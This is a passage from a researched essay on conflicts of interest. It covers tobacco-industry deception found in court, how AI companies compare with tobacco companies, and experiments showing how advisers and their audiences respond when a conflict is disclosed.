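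The published statement gave readers good reason to be wary, and The Independent mentioned the funding in its report. But the statement didn't disclose how long the relationship had lasted, who had chosen the project, or what Enstrom had told his funders. Even the full history doesn't show how far the results were biased, if at all. To judge that, a reader has to examine the methods.

Disclosure in this field is still incomplete. *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) examined 553 publications from 2010 to 2021 by ten authors who had received direct or indirect tobacco funding. Declarations of funding and conflicts were fully accessible for only 61% of the publications.

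### What the companies knew

The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999, alleging a decades-long conspiracy to deceive the public. After a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had intentionally defrauded smokers. She found that they falsely denied that smoking and second-hand smoke caused disease and that nicotine was addictive, and that they misled smokers about "light" cigarettes.

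The evidence about what individuals knew was strong. In a 1971 television interview, the president of Philip Morris denied that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. In 1963, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was selling "an addictive drug". William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who said smoking didn't cause disease. He said executives discussed how to respond to the evidence, not whether it was valid.

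Kessler inferred much of the rest from circumstantial evidence. If a company had established through research that smoking was addictive and acknowledged this in memos, she thought it absurd to suppose that its chief executive did not know it when he publicly denied it. R.J. Reynolds (2010) objected in a petition to the Supreme Court that nobody had found that any individual had said something he believed to be false.

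The appeals court had already rejected a similar argument. It doubted that a judge could find a company liable for fraud by adding together what different employees knew. But it held that Kessler had also found intent in particular executives, and that reckless disregard for the truth was enough. It upheld most of her ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's history of tobacco litigation. Kessler did not find proof, however, that the companies had deliberately avoided selling less hazardous cigarettes, as the government had claimed.

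### Deception and sincere belief

The executives' denials after 1964 are evidence about lying but reveal little about self-serving bias, because a person with that bias believes what he says. The appeals court drew the same distinction when it wrote that it was not dealing with "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade".

The years from 1953 to 1964 are harder to classify. Scientists had not yet reached a consensus, and an executive might sincerely have thought the case unproven. But Kessler found that during this period the companies acknowledged the growing evidence in private while denying it in public, so sincere doubt can't excuse the campaign as a whole. Recklessness is even harder to separate from bias. An executive who avoids reading his company's research may not know what it shows, much as a doctor with a fee at stake may stop reading once she has found reasons to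 enrol a patient.

The outside scientists are more likely to have sincerely believed what they said. In 1979 Enstrom published a review suggesting that second-hand smoke might be among the causes of rising lung cancer rates in non-smokers, and the industry criticized it. In the early 1990s a Philip Morris employee remarked that Enstrom seemed to have changed his mind about smoking and mortality. The documents don't show why. Enstrom later argued in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* that critics had misrepresented the evidence and silenced science. Kabat was still defending his study with Enstrom in 2024, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Much of what we’ve been told about secondhand smoke is wrong*. Both men seem more likely to have believed their claims than to have made them for money, although money may have strengthened their belief.

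An industry can distort a scientific debate without corrupting anyone, by funding scientists who already agree with it. Suppose 100 scientists study second-hand smoke, and 10 of them sincerely doubt that it is harmful. A tobacco company that pays for those 10 to do research, attend conferences and testify can make a 90–10 split look almost even. All 10 can truthfully say that the money didn't change their minds. But the public will hear from them far more often than it would have otherwise, and disclosing their funding doesn't reveal how many scientists disagree with them.

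### Comparing AI companies with tobacco companies

The most damning part of the tobacco case fits AI companies badly, though critics often compare the two. Cigarette makers publicly denied a harm that they privately acknowledged, whereas several AI company leaders have publicly said that their technology could cause a catastrophe. The evidence also differs. By the 1960s researchers could count deaths among smokers, but the AI catastrophe that these leaders describe hasn't happened. AI executives therefore have no settled answer about the risk to conceal, although they can conceal test results or incidents that bear on it.

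This uncertainty makes deliberate deception on the central question less likely than it was with tobacco, but leaves more room for self-serving bias. An AI executive judging whether the company's next model is safe enough has to weigh incomplete evidence, and people with a stake in the answer persuade themselves most easily when the evidence is incomplete.

A company may also admit a danger and keep selling the product. One cigarette maker, Liggett, broke with the others and admitted that smoking caused cancer and was addictive. Kessler found that Liggett had left the conspiracy and imposed no injunction on it, but it was still selling cigarettes. Liggett's candour helped smokers and the government's case, and it is probably a closer parallel to the AI leaders' warnings than the other companies' denials are.

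The comparison with tobacco is more useful for thinking about who controls the data. Smokers of low-tar cigarettes compensate by inhaling more deeply or smoking more, which cancels the supposed benefit. The appeals court said trial evidence suggested that tobacco companies for some time understood this better than regulators or public health researchers, while promoting these brands to worried smokers. The US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its programme for a less hazardous cigarette, partly because they had expertise it lacked. AI companies likewise know things about their unreleased models that outsiders can't check without access.

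If an AI company pays for outside safety research, or decides which researchers can study its models, the questions most threatening to the company could go unasked even if every resulting paper is honest and correct. The records of the Center for Indoor Air Research suggest a way to check for this by comparing the topics that company executives choose with those that independent scientists choose. Outsiders could do this without proving that anyone had lied, but they would need to know which proposals the company rejected as well as which it funded.

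## How advisers behave after disclosing a conflict

Subtracting the usual amount from an agent's valuation corrects for bias only if the agent doesn't exaggerate more when the buyer knows about the commission. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure changes how much advisers exaggerate, using jars of coins. Advisers exaggerated more when their audience knew about the conflict, and the audience didn't subtract enough to make up for it. The experiment is the best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire, but later work supports its finding about advisers more strongly than its finding about their audience.

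### The coin-jar experiment

The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, advisers examined a jar of coins up close, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators could earn $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if they missed by more than $5.

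Advisers worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Aligned pay:** the adviser earned more if the estimate was accurate, and the estimator knew this.
- **Hidden conflict:** the adviser earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimator didn't know.
- **Disclosed conflict:** the adviser's pay was the same as with a hidden conflict, but a note in large type under the advice told the estimator about it.

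Advisers also recorded what they privately thought each jar was worth and could earn a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. This let the researchers compare the advisers' beliefs with what they told the estimators. The averages below come from Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| Average, in dollars | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
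| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Advice | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Distance between advice and guess, in either direction | 3.61 | 5.17 | 7.64 |
| Estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

Advisers suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed when the conflict was hidden, and $7.10 more when they knew the estimator would learn about it. Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but estimators' discounting, which Cain measures as the gap between the advice and their guesses, grew by only $2.47. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned about a fifth less.

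The increases in exaggeration and in estimators' errors were statistically significant. The changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the extra discounting could be due to chance.

Advisers with a disclosed conflict privately valued the jars at almost the same amount as those with a hidden one, so they didn't believe most of what they had added to their advice. The coin-jar study is therefore mainly evidence about people who know they are exaggerating, unlike the experiment in which advisers to buyers and sellers sincerely disagreed about what a company was worth.

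### A problem with the jars

The jars held $18.16 on average, but advisers with no reason to exaggerate thought they held only $15.62. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could move further from the right answer. But estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly right. They lost money because they guessed much too high on some jars and much too low on others.

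Cain also analysed the results as if each jar had held the amount that advisers with aligned pay thought it did. On that basis, disclosure cut estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42 a round and raised advisers' earnings from $2.08 to $2.60, and both changes were significant. The adjustment is reasonable, but the participants were not playing for these recalculated amounts.

The analysis also leaves out two suggestions, of one cent and $4,000, both from one adviser with a disclosed conflict. Leaving out the $4,000 suggestion made the effect of disclosure on advice look smaller, so the researchers can't have done it to strengthen their result.

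Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the experiment online, showing people photographs of jars along with the average advice from the original study. After the same adjustment, people who received the higher advice with disclosure were off by $6.49, compared with $4.85 for those who received the lower advice without it. Robertson didn't retest the advisers, so his results confirm that people subtract too little from inflated advice, but not that disclosure makes advisers inflate it.

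Ignoring the adviser would have been worse still. People who received no advice at all missed by $11.65 on average.

### House prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, replaced the jars with houses, whose prices people could judge better. In the version in Cain's dissertation, which had 261 participants, estimators guessed the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses from a photograph, a map and basic facts about each. Advisers also had each house's tax valuation and the prices of similar houses nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write by hand that they earned more if the estimate was high.

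The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, and disclosing that they had no conflict made no difference to their advice. Advisers with a conflict behaved much as they had with the jars.

| Average | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $236,138 | $255,394 | +$19,256 |
| Amount the estimator subtracted | $11,216 | $25,609 | +$14,393 |
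| Estimator's guess | $221,209 | $229,605 | +$8,396 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.37 | $0.87 | −$0.50 |

(The first two changes don't subtract exactly to the third because some advice went to two estimators.)

This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, and discounting generally moved their guesses closer to the truth. If advisers had still suggested $236,000, as they did when the conflict was hidden, subtracting $25,609 would have brought the average guess down to about $210,000. This calculation is crude, since people may subtract less from a less extreme figure, but it suggests that disclosure failed mainly because of how the advisers responded to it.

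Estimators guessed higher on average with disclosure, but that difference could be due to chance. Their earnings fell by more than a third, a statistically significant drop. As with the jars, they seem to have lost money because their guesses were both somewhat higher and more scattered.

In both experiments, participants learned the true values after some of the later rounds. This feedback didn't reduce the harm, but they received it in only a few rounds and had little chance to learn from it.

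### Why they exaggerate more

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, to offset the discount they expect people to apply to their advice, or they may feel that disclosing the conflict makes biased advice more acceptable, which is called moral licensing. The 2011 paper reports a separate test of each explanation, and Loewenstein and colleagues summarise both tests.

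In the first study, many of the advisers who changed their advice in response to disclosure exaggerated more, as the researchers had expected. A smaller group exaggerated less because they thought a client who knew about the conflict would dismiss an obviously inflated figure. Loewenstein and colleagues call this "strategic restraint".

An average can therefore hide opposite reactions. In the house-price experiment, the standard deviation of advice across advisers was also higher when they had to disclose their conflict, at about $56,000 compared with $36,000 when they did not disclose it. Even a buyer who knew how much advisers exaggerate on average would often subtract the wrong amount from a particular adviser's figure.

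The way these experiments paid advisers may have encouraged strategic exaggeration. In the house-price study, an adviser's pay stopped rising once the buyer's estimate was $50,000 too high. An adviser who expects the buyer to believe him has no reason to exaggerate by more than that, but one who expects the buyer to subtract $20,000 has to exaggerate by $70,000 to earn the maximum. A real agent's commission keeps rising with the price, so he has no such target.

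In the second study, people judged advisers who gave biased advice to mislead a client. They considered this less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. Loewenstein and colleagues describe this as strong evidence for moral licensing. But the study measured people's opinions, so we don't know how much of the extra $19,000 came from advisers feeling less guilty about misleading clients.

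Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by about $31,000 relative to their private estimates, although they would probably have earned more by exaggerating further. Perhaps they held back because they felt uneasy about misleading the buyer or feared they wouldn't be believed.

Experts with a self-serving bias feel less guilt to begin with, so disclosure relieves less of it, but they could still exaggerate strategically if they worry that patients or investors will wrongly discount good advice. For example, a doctor who sincerely believes in a drug might stress its benefits more after mentioning her consulting fee, and feel that she was only correcting for unfair suspicion.

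### Which part of the claim holds up

In 2019 Sunita Sah, who has often worked with Cain and Loewenstein, repeated the main house-price experiment with small changes to the recipients' part. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the replication as successful.

That label describes the advisers better than their clients. Sah found little or no evidence that clients made higher estimates, were less accurate or discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict. But when she combined her data with the original study's, she found that clients were financially worse off with disclosure.

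In the first experiment of Sah and Loewenstein's 2014 study, *Nothing to declare*, 97 advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 409 were filled in. Each advised someone who could see only nine of the dots and would earn $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if that person guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high.

Advisers overstated the number of dots by 29 on average when the conflict was hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose it. They knew the exact answer, so honest error can't explain the difference. Disclosure also doubled the share of advisers whose advice was too high to earn the recipient the reward, from 33% to 67%. Recipients' guesses rose from 14 dots too high to 100 too high. Their average earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.65, although that drop could be due to chance.

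There is good evidence that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate more, at least when ordinary people play advisers who can't refuse the conflict. Four experiments using three different tasks found this effect. There is weaker but mostly consistent evidence that recipients lose money when the conflict is disclosed. The evidence that disclosure leads recipients to make higher estimates is inconsistent. The effect was large in the dot task, where recipients knew almost nothing, and weak or absent in the house task, where they had facts of their own.

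These results don't show that disclosure usually does harm. Cain warns against that conclusion, since nobody has tested a representative sample of real disclosures.

### Professional norms

Most of the advisers in these experiments were students or members of the public who had never sworn an oath or joined a profession. They may have thought exaggeration was acceptable in a game that paid for high estimates. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) tested whether disclosure has a different effect when people think an adviser should put the client first.

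Disclosing a conflict of interest generally made lay participants' financial advice more biased and their medical advice less biased. They tended to see self-interest as normal in financial advice, but thought the patient should come first in medical advice. Among professional financial and medical advisers, disclosure typically reduced bias. Sah's explanation is that disclosure reminds advisers how people in their position are supposed to behave, and they then move closer to that standard, whatever it is.

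This can explain both the original results and the exceptions. A student who writes "I am paid based on how high your estimate is" may be reminded of the rules of a game, while a doctor who tells a patient about a fee may be reminded of her duty to the patient. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Calories and conflict* (2021) concludes that where self-interest is the norm, an organisation may need to change the norm before introducing disclosure.

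Cain and Banker are less optimistic. They argue that experiments in which disclosure helps are often a poor guide to real life, because disclosure works best when the setting makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A reminder to put patients first can restrain a doctor who is tempted to mislead, but it does much less for one who already believes the treatment that pays her more is also the best one.

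Sah's results with professionals are still the most relevant evidence here on how real experts react to disclosing a conflict, and they count against any general claim that disclosure makes experts' advice worse. But doctors and financial advisers may be more careful than usual when they take part in a study, especially if the task reminds them of professional standards.

Experts also often work in organisations, where colleagues can change what seems normal. Cain reviews experiments in which groups cooperated less with other groups than individuals did with each other, and made less generous offers when dividing money. He suspects that groups of advisers would bend disclosure rules at least as readily as individuals. This is plausible, but none of the experiments tested disclosure, and a firm with a strong client-first culture might well behave better than its members would alone.

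### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In all the experiments with coins, houses and dots, advisers had to accept the pay they were given. Many real advisers can avoid a conflict of interest. A doctor can decline a drug company's lunch, and an analyst can sell her shares in a company before writing about it.

In their second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers could be paid $10 if the person they advised guessed at least 100 dots too high, or $5 if the guess was accurate. When nobody would learn their choice, 63% chose the conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. On average, advisers overstated the number by 62 dots without disclosure and by 8 with it, and the share of recipients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

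Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average ($1.79) than those who accepted it ($3.33). Of those who refused, 74% gave an ethical reason. People may describe their own motives generously, but the lower earnings suggest that these advisers weren't simply choosing whatever paid best.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group in which disclosure was voluntary. Advisers in that group chose whether to accept the conflict and whether to reveal their pay, and recipients learned if their adviser had kept it secret.

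| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average overstatement, all advisers (dots) | 57 | 23 | 32 |
| Average overstatement, advisers who accepted (dots) | 144 | 146 | 136 |
| Recipients who guessed correctly | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Recipients' average earnings | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

Disclosure helped recipients here because it led fewer advisers to accept the conflict, and those who refused it gave almost perfectly accurate advice. Disclosure hardly changed the advice of those who accepted the conflict. They overstated the number of dots by about 140 in all three groups.

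Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure. All 65 advisers who refused the conflict chose to disclose that they had refused it, mostly because they wanted to appear trustworthy. Of the 20 who accepted the conflict, 11 disclosed that they had accepted it, although this was unflattering. But recipients were told when an adviser chose not to disclose. In most real settings, a missing disclosure is easy to overlook, so an adviser with something to hide has less reason to give up the conflict.

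### How far avoidance works outside the laboratory

Disclosure can deter people from accepting a conflict of interest only if they know beforehand that they will have to disclose it. If a disclosure rule takes effect after a consultant has signed a contract, the consultant already has the conflict, as the advisers in the coin-jar study did.

Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure is useful because it discourages large conflicts more than small ones. A paid holiday tempts a doctor more than a free pen does, but it is also more embarrassing to disclose. They point to Washington, D.C., which required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs. Spending on marketing, including gifts to doctors, tended to fall there between 2007 and 2010. Without a comparison to similar cities, we can't tell how much of the fall came from disclosure.

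Evidence from US states with public disclosure laws fits the argument less well. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues in which payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 but rose for those who accepted more. If the laws caused both changes, they reduced the payments that mattered least to doctors and increased the larger ones. Embarrassment may not be enough to deter doctors from accepting large sums.

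Advisers can also keep a conflict and avoid having to disclose it. Cain found that when disclosure might otherwise work, advisers may go out of their way to avoid meeting the technical conditions that require it, even if this leaves them worse off. For example, if a hospital requires doctors to disclose any company tie worth $20,000 or more, a doctor could accept $19,000 and have nothing to report.

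Disclosure is therefore most likely to improve advice when the adviser can afford to refuse the conflict, knows about the requirement in advance, and can't easily get around it. A doctor who is offered a speaking fee may meet all of these conditions. A founder who owns a large share of a company and has to judge whether its product is safe can usually avoid the conflict only by giving up the shares or handing the decision to someone else. If the founder keeps both, disclosure can still remind them of a duty to the public, but it can't lead them to avoid the conflict, which is how it helped most in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments.

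## How people respond when told of a conflict

Disclosure helps an audience only if people make better decisions because of it. Buyers in the house-price experiment subtracted something from the agent's figure, but not enough. In other experiments, some people followed bad advice more often once they knew about the adviser's stake, some trusted the adviser more, and some turned against an honest adviser.

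### Subtracting too little

Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth between $190,000 and $230,000, and an agent who earns a commission says it is worth $255,000. The buyer lowers that figure until it sounds believable and stops at about $230,000, the top of the range. If the agent had said $150,000, the buyer would have worked upwards and stopped at about $190,000, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

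Many people who are told of a conflict don't discount the expert's advice at all. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of patients in cancer trials had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, cites another in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected.

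It helps to have a second figure to compare. Cain and colleagues tested this in the last study of their 2011 paper. People who heard from a single adviser with a conflict took the advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. People who heard from two advisers, one with a conflict and one without, gave the conflicted advice less weight. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only under four conditions:

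- People knew that the unbiased adviser had no conflict.
- They knew that the other adviser had one.
- The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
- Both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

The third condition is the troubling one because people least need a warning when the bias is already obvious. An expert who sincerely believes a slightly inflated figure will rarely seem obviously biased.

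Robertson also found that disclosure improved laypeople's performance when they had access to an unbiased adviser. Having that access mattered more than anything else he tested, but laypeople were poor at judging when they needed it. A patient who doesn't doubt her doctor is unlikely to pay for a second opinion, so Robertson suggests that policymakers might subsidise second opinions or require them.

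### Following advice they trust less

In the first of Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's six experiments, 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh played a game. One person in each pair advised the other to choose lottery A or lottery B, each decided by the roll of a die. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Most advisers would get their own roll only if their partner chose B. Some of these advisers had to write this by hand on the advice form, and others had to keep quiet about it. The partner then read the full list of prizes and chose while the adviser watched.

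When the adviser recommended B, 81% of partners chose it if the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53% if the adviser hid it. Partners who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They could see every prize, so they did not need to rely on the adviser's knowledge.

The researchers then raised the top prize to a $50 voucher and widened the gap between the lotteries. Fewer people now followed bad advice when the conflict was hidden (36%), but disclosure still raised the share to 82%. In a version where only the adviser knew what one of the prizes was, disclosure raised it from 64% to 87%.

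Sah and colleagues attribute this burden of disclosure partly to the "panhandler effect". Once the adviser has said "I get nothing if you choose A", choosing A means refusing a request in person, like walking past a beggar who has asked for money, so people may give in without feeling generous.

The other pressure is insinuation anxiety, the worry that refusing advice will look like an accusation. If a doctor hasn't mentioned a fee for recommending a drug, the doctor can assume that a patient who refuses it is cautious or satisfied with their current drug. Once the doctor has disclosed the fee, the refusal can look like a sign that the patient thinks the advice is biased.

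In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) tested this pressure in three imagined medical situations and on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. On the ferry, a well-dressed man offered more than 250 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. He then let them swap the $5 for a mystery lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average below $5. Only 8% took the lottery when he made no recommendation, and 20% when he recommended it. When he added that he would earn a bonus if they took it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. Passengers reported that they didn't want to suggest he was biased or to cost him his bonus.

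The ferry experiment is good evidence that the effect occurs outside a laboratory, but most passengers still kept their $5, and those who gave it up lost little. In the imagined medical situations, the anxiety persisted whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict was large or small.

### Relieving the pressure

If the pressure comes from facing the adviser, it should ease when someone else discloses the conflict. Sah and colleagues tested this by giving the person being advised the same information in a private note. When the adviser recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people who read the note chose it, compared with 84% of those whose adviser disclosed the conflict in person. Trust was about equally low in both groups, so the note gave the same warning with less pressure.

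Another experiment separated the effect of disclosing by private note from the effect of the adviser not knowing about the note. When the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, 92% of people followed the bad advice. That fell to 72% when people read about the conflict in a note and were told the adviser knew about the note, and to 47% when they were told the adviser did not know. People evidently found it easier to refuse when the adviser could take the refusal as a difference of opinion about the prizes.

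Letting people reconsider in private also helped. In another experiment, 88% of people whose adviser had disclosed a conflict followed the bad advice while the adviser was present. The share fell to 50% when they could change their minds after the adviser left. Among people whose adviser had not disclosed the conflict, only 28% followed the advice at first, and nobody changed their mind later.

These remedies mostly undo harm that disclosure caused. After a private note, 52% of people followed bad advice, almost the same as the 53% who did so without any warning in the first experiment, even though the worse lottery was less attractive by comparison in the later experiment. Sah and colleagues never directly compared third-party disclosure with no disclosure, so their results don't show that it protects people.

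Privacy didn't remove the whole effect either. When people made their only choice after the adviser had left, 59% followed bad advice if they knew about the conflict and 15% if they didn't. The researchers think some of the pressure remains. Kindness may explain part of the effect, since only people who knew about the conflict knew that the adviser stood to receive a $5 voucher. If so, the experiments probably overstate how often people would accept a serious loss. People may give up a chance at a gift card to do a stranger a favour, but few patients would accept a worse operation so that the surgeon could earn a fee. On the other hand, a patient has to face the same doctor again, which should make it more awkward to imply that the doctor is biased.

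### Taking a bias as a sign of expertise

Localised prostate cancer usually grows slowly, and surgery and radiation have similar results after five years. Patients often hear the diagnosis from a surgeon, and some surgeons volunteer that they are biased towards surgery. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) analysed transcripts of more than 250 such consultations at four American veterans' hospitals. Six months after the consultation, 71% of patients whose surgeon had admitted a bias had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of other patients. Before the consultation, the first group had been no keener on surgery than the second.

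The surgeons chose whether to mention their bias, and those who did may also have recommended surgery more firmly. To test the effect of disclosure alone, the researchers showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon, with or without a clip in which he admitted the bias. Of those who saw the clip, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The gap was 9 percentage points, compared with 45 among the real patients, which suggests that something other than disclosure caused most of the difference in the real patients' choices. However, men imagining a diagnosis may also react less strongly than men who have received one.

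The men who saw the clip trusted the surgeon's expertise more. But the actor also reminded them that, as a surgeon, he knew more about surgery than about radiation, which is both a warning and a claim to expertise. He also disclosed a professional leaning, and patients might respond less favorably to a surgeon who disclosed a payment. Even so, Loewenstein, Sah and Cain suggest that patients may take payments from a drug company as a sign that their doctor is an expert on its drugs.

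Disclosing that an endorsement is paid can also make readers more willing to trust it. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, showed young adults a real blogger's post praising a website for finding flats. In one version, the blogger disclosed in large bold type that the company had paid for the review. Readers of that version thought she was more of an expert and were more likely to say they would take her advice. Fewer than half of them remembered the disclosure. A hurried reader may take the payment as a sign that the company valued the blogger's opinion, without considering that it could bias her.

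When the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, the post became less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as the version without a disclosure. How much people thought about the disclosure probably explains why trust rose here but fell in the die-roll experiments. Participants in those experiments had little to think about except a handwritten note about the adviser's reward, whereas the blog's readers also had ten tips on making a small room look bigger.

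### Distrusting honest advisers

Most advisers in the die-roll experiments gave bad advice, so they deserved the distrust. Sah and Feiler, in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, studied how people respond to good advice. In their first experiment, 374 employed graduates chose between two "portfolios", which were lotteries worth $17 and $13 on average. Every adviser recommended the better one. Some disclosed that they would earn a $10 bonus if the client chose it, so the adviser and the client wanted the same thing.

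After this disclosure, 33% of clients wanted a different adviser for their next decision, compared with 14% of clients who heard nothing about a bonus. Clients who could see every prize, and could therefore check the advice, were just as affected. Among them, 13% chose the worse portfolio after a disclosure, compared with 4% without one, so some harmed themselves by rejecting good advice. In a later experiment, advisers who appeared to volunteer the information fared no better. Half of their clients wanted to replace them, compared with 27% when the adviser disclosed nothing.

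Sah and Feiler call this the disclosure penalty. They think people wonder what sort of person gets into such a position, as well as whether the advice is sound. Checking the advice doesn't settle their doubts about the person.

People often give more weight to a statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker if others believed it. Sah and Feiler also tested advisers in this position by attaching a bonus to the worse portfolio, so an adviser who recommended the better one gave up money.

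| Adviser's bonus depends on | Adviser recommends | Clients who want a new adviser, no disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better portfolio | Better portfolio | 14% | 33% |
| Worse portfolio | Worse portfolio | 32% | 56% |
| Worse portfolio | Better portfolio | 19% | 20% |

In the last row, clients who learned that their adviser had sacrificed a bonus for them were no more loyal than clients who knew nothing about it. Sah and Feiler conclude that clients' suspicion about the bonus cancelled out the credit they gave the adviser for the sacrifice. They report that the suspicion eases when clients learn that the conflict arose for reasons outside the adviser's control, which an adviser who chose the arrangement can't claim.

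The last two rows also show a benefit of disclosure. Bad advice made clients 13 percentage points more likely than good advice to want a new adviser when the conflict was undisclosed, and 36 points more likely when it was disclosed. Disclosure therefore helped clients tell a self-serving adviser from an honest one, though it didn't improve the honest adviser's standing.

### How experts read research with a conflict

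Doctors can be very wary of company-funded studies. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 survey by Kesselheim and colleagues, in which 500 specialists in internal medicine were half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in an industry-funded trial as one tested in a trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health. That seems harsh for a well-run trial, since researchers find little bias when they look at funding alone and compare trials that ask the same question.

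Peer reviewers, who judge papers before publication, seem to react much less. In a trial published in the BMJ in 2019, John and colleagues randomly assigned whether or not reviewers at a medical journal saw authors' declarations of conflicts. Both groups rated the papers about the same.

Barrios and colleagues surveyed members of leading economics networks, other academic economists, and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings, seven of them in economics, and rated how much they believed each one. After learning of a conflict of interest, they reported trusting the result 28% less on average.

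That figure is approximate because people chose phrases, which the researchers converted into numbers. They counted a conflict that "somewhat" undermined trust as a 20% fall and one that "seriously" undermined it as a 50% fall. The differences between types of conflict are more reliable than the overall level.

| Conflict | Fall in trust | Estimated loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Company that supplied the data can review the paper first | 52% | 58% |
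| Author is seeking a seat on a company board | 42% | 47% |
| Consulting fee from an interested company | 40% | 41% |
| Research grant from an interested company | 34% | 35% |
| Author was a paid expert witness for a private company | 36% | 37% |
| Author was a paid expert witness for the government | 21% | 22% |
| Author has written a book supporting the same conclusion | 12% | 13% |

People cared more about a company's control over a paper than about the size of a payment. A $1 million consulting fee reduced trust by 44%, and a $10,000 fee reduced it by 37%. Trust rose by 12% when the company that supplied the data had given up its right to review the paper. This fits the evidence from drug trials that a funder's influence matters more than its money.

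Experts were more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. For a paper on a trading strategy whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among economists who study competition between firms. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, it fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among competition economists. Barrios and colleagues think specialists underestimate their close colleagues' bias, because they didn't trust the findings in their own field any less at the start, as they might have if they had already allowed for conflicts they knew to be common.

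The economists also thought better of their own disclosures than of other people's. When asked whether their past disclosures had been adequate, 78% gave an unqualified yes, while only 2% said the same of academic economists in general.

### Working out how much a conflict should cost

Barrios and colleagues estimate that a paper with a conflict should move a reader's beliefs 61% as far as an otherwise identical paper without one. Their estimate comes from a model that starts with how often published findings are true.

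Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 50 are true. Their studies detect 80% of the true effects and wrongly report 5% of the false ones. On average, they will report 40 real effects and 2.5 false ones, so 94% of the effects they report are real.

Now suppose that researchers with a conflict turn half of their negative results into positive ones, through choices they may not notice making. They report 5 of the 10 real effects they would have missed, but also 23.75 of the 47.5 false ones they would have correctly rejected. That makes 45 real effects and 26.25 false ones, so only 63% of the effects they report are real, compared with 94% without the conflict. An effect reported by researchers with this conflict is therefore about a third less likely to be real.

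A reader's trust should fall by less than that on learning of a conflict, because a sensible reader already allowed for the possibility. If *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that the reader expected to have a conflict, the loss of value is:

*r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*))

Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts in 39% of the papers that the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, published between 2019 and 2023. With *r* = 0.28 and *λ* = 0.39, the formula gives a loss of 39%, leaving 61%.

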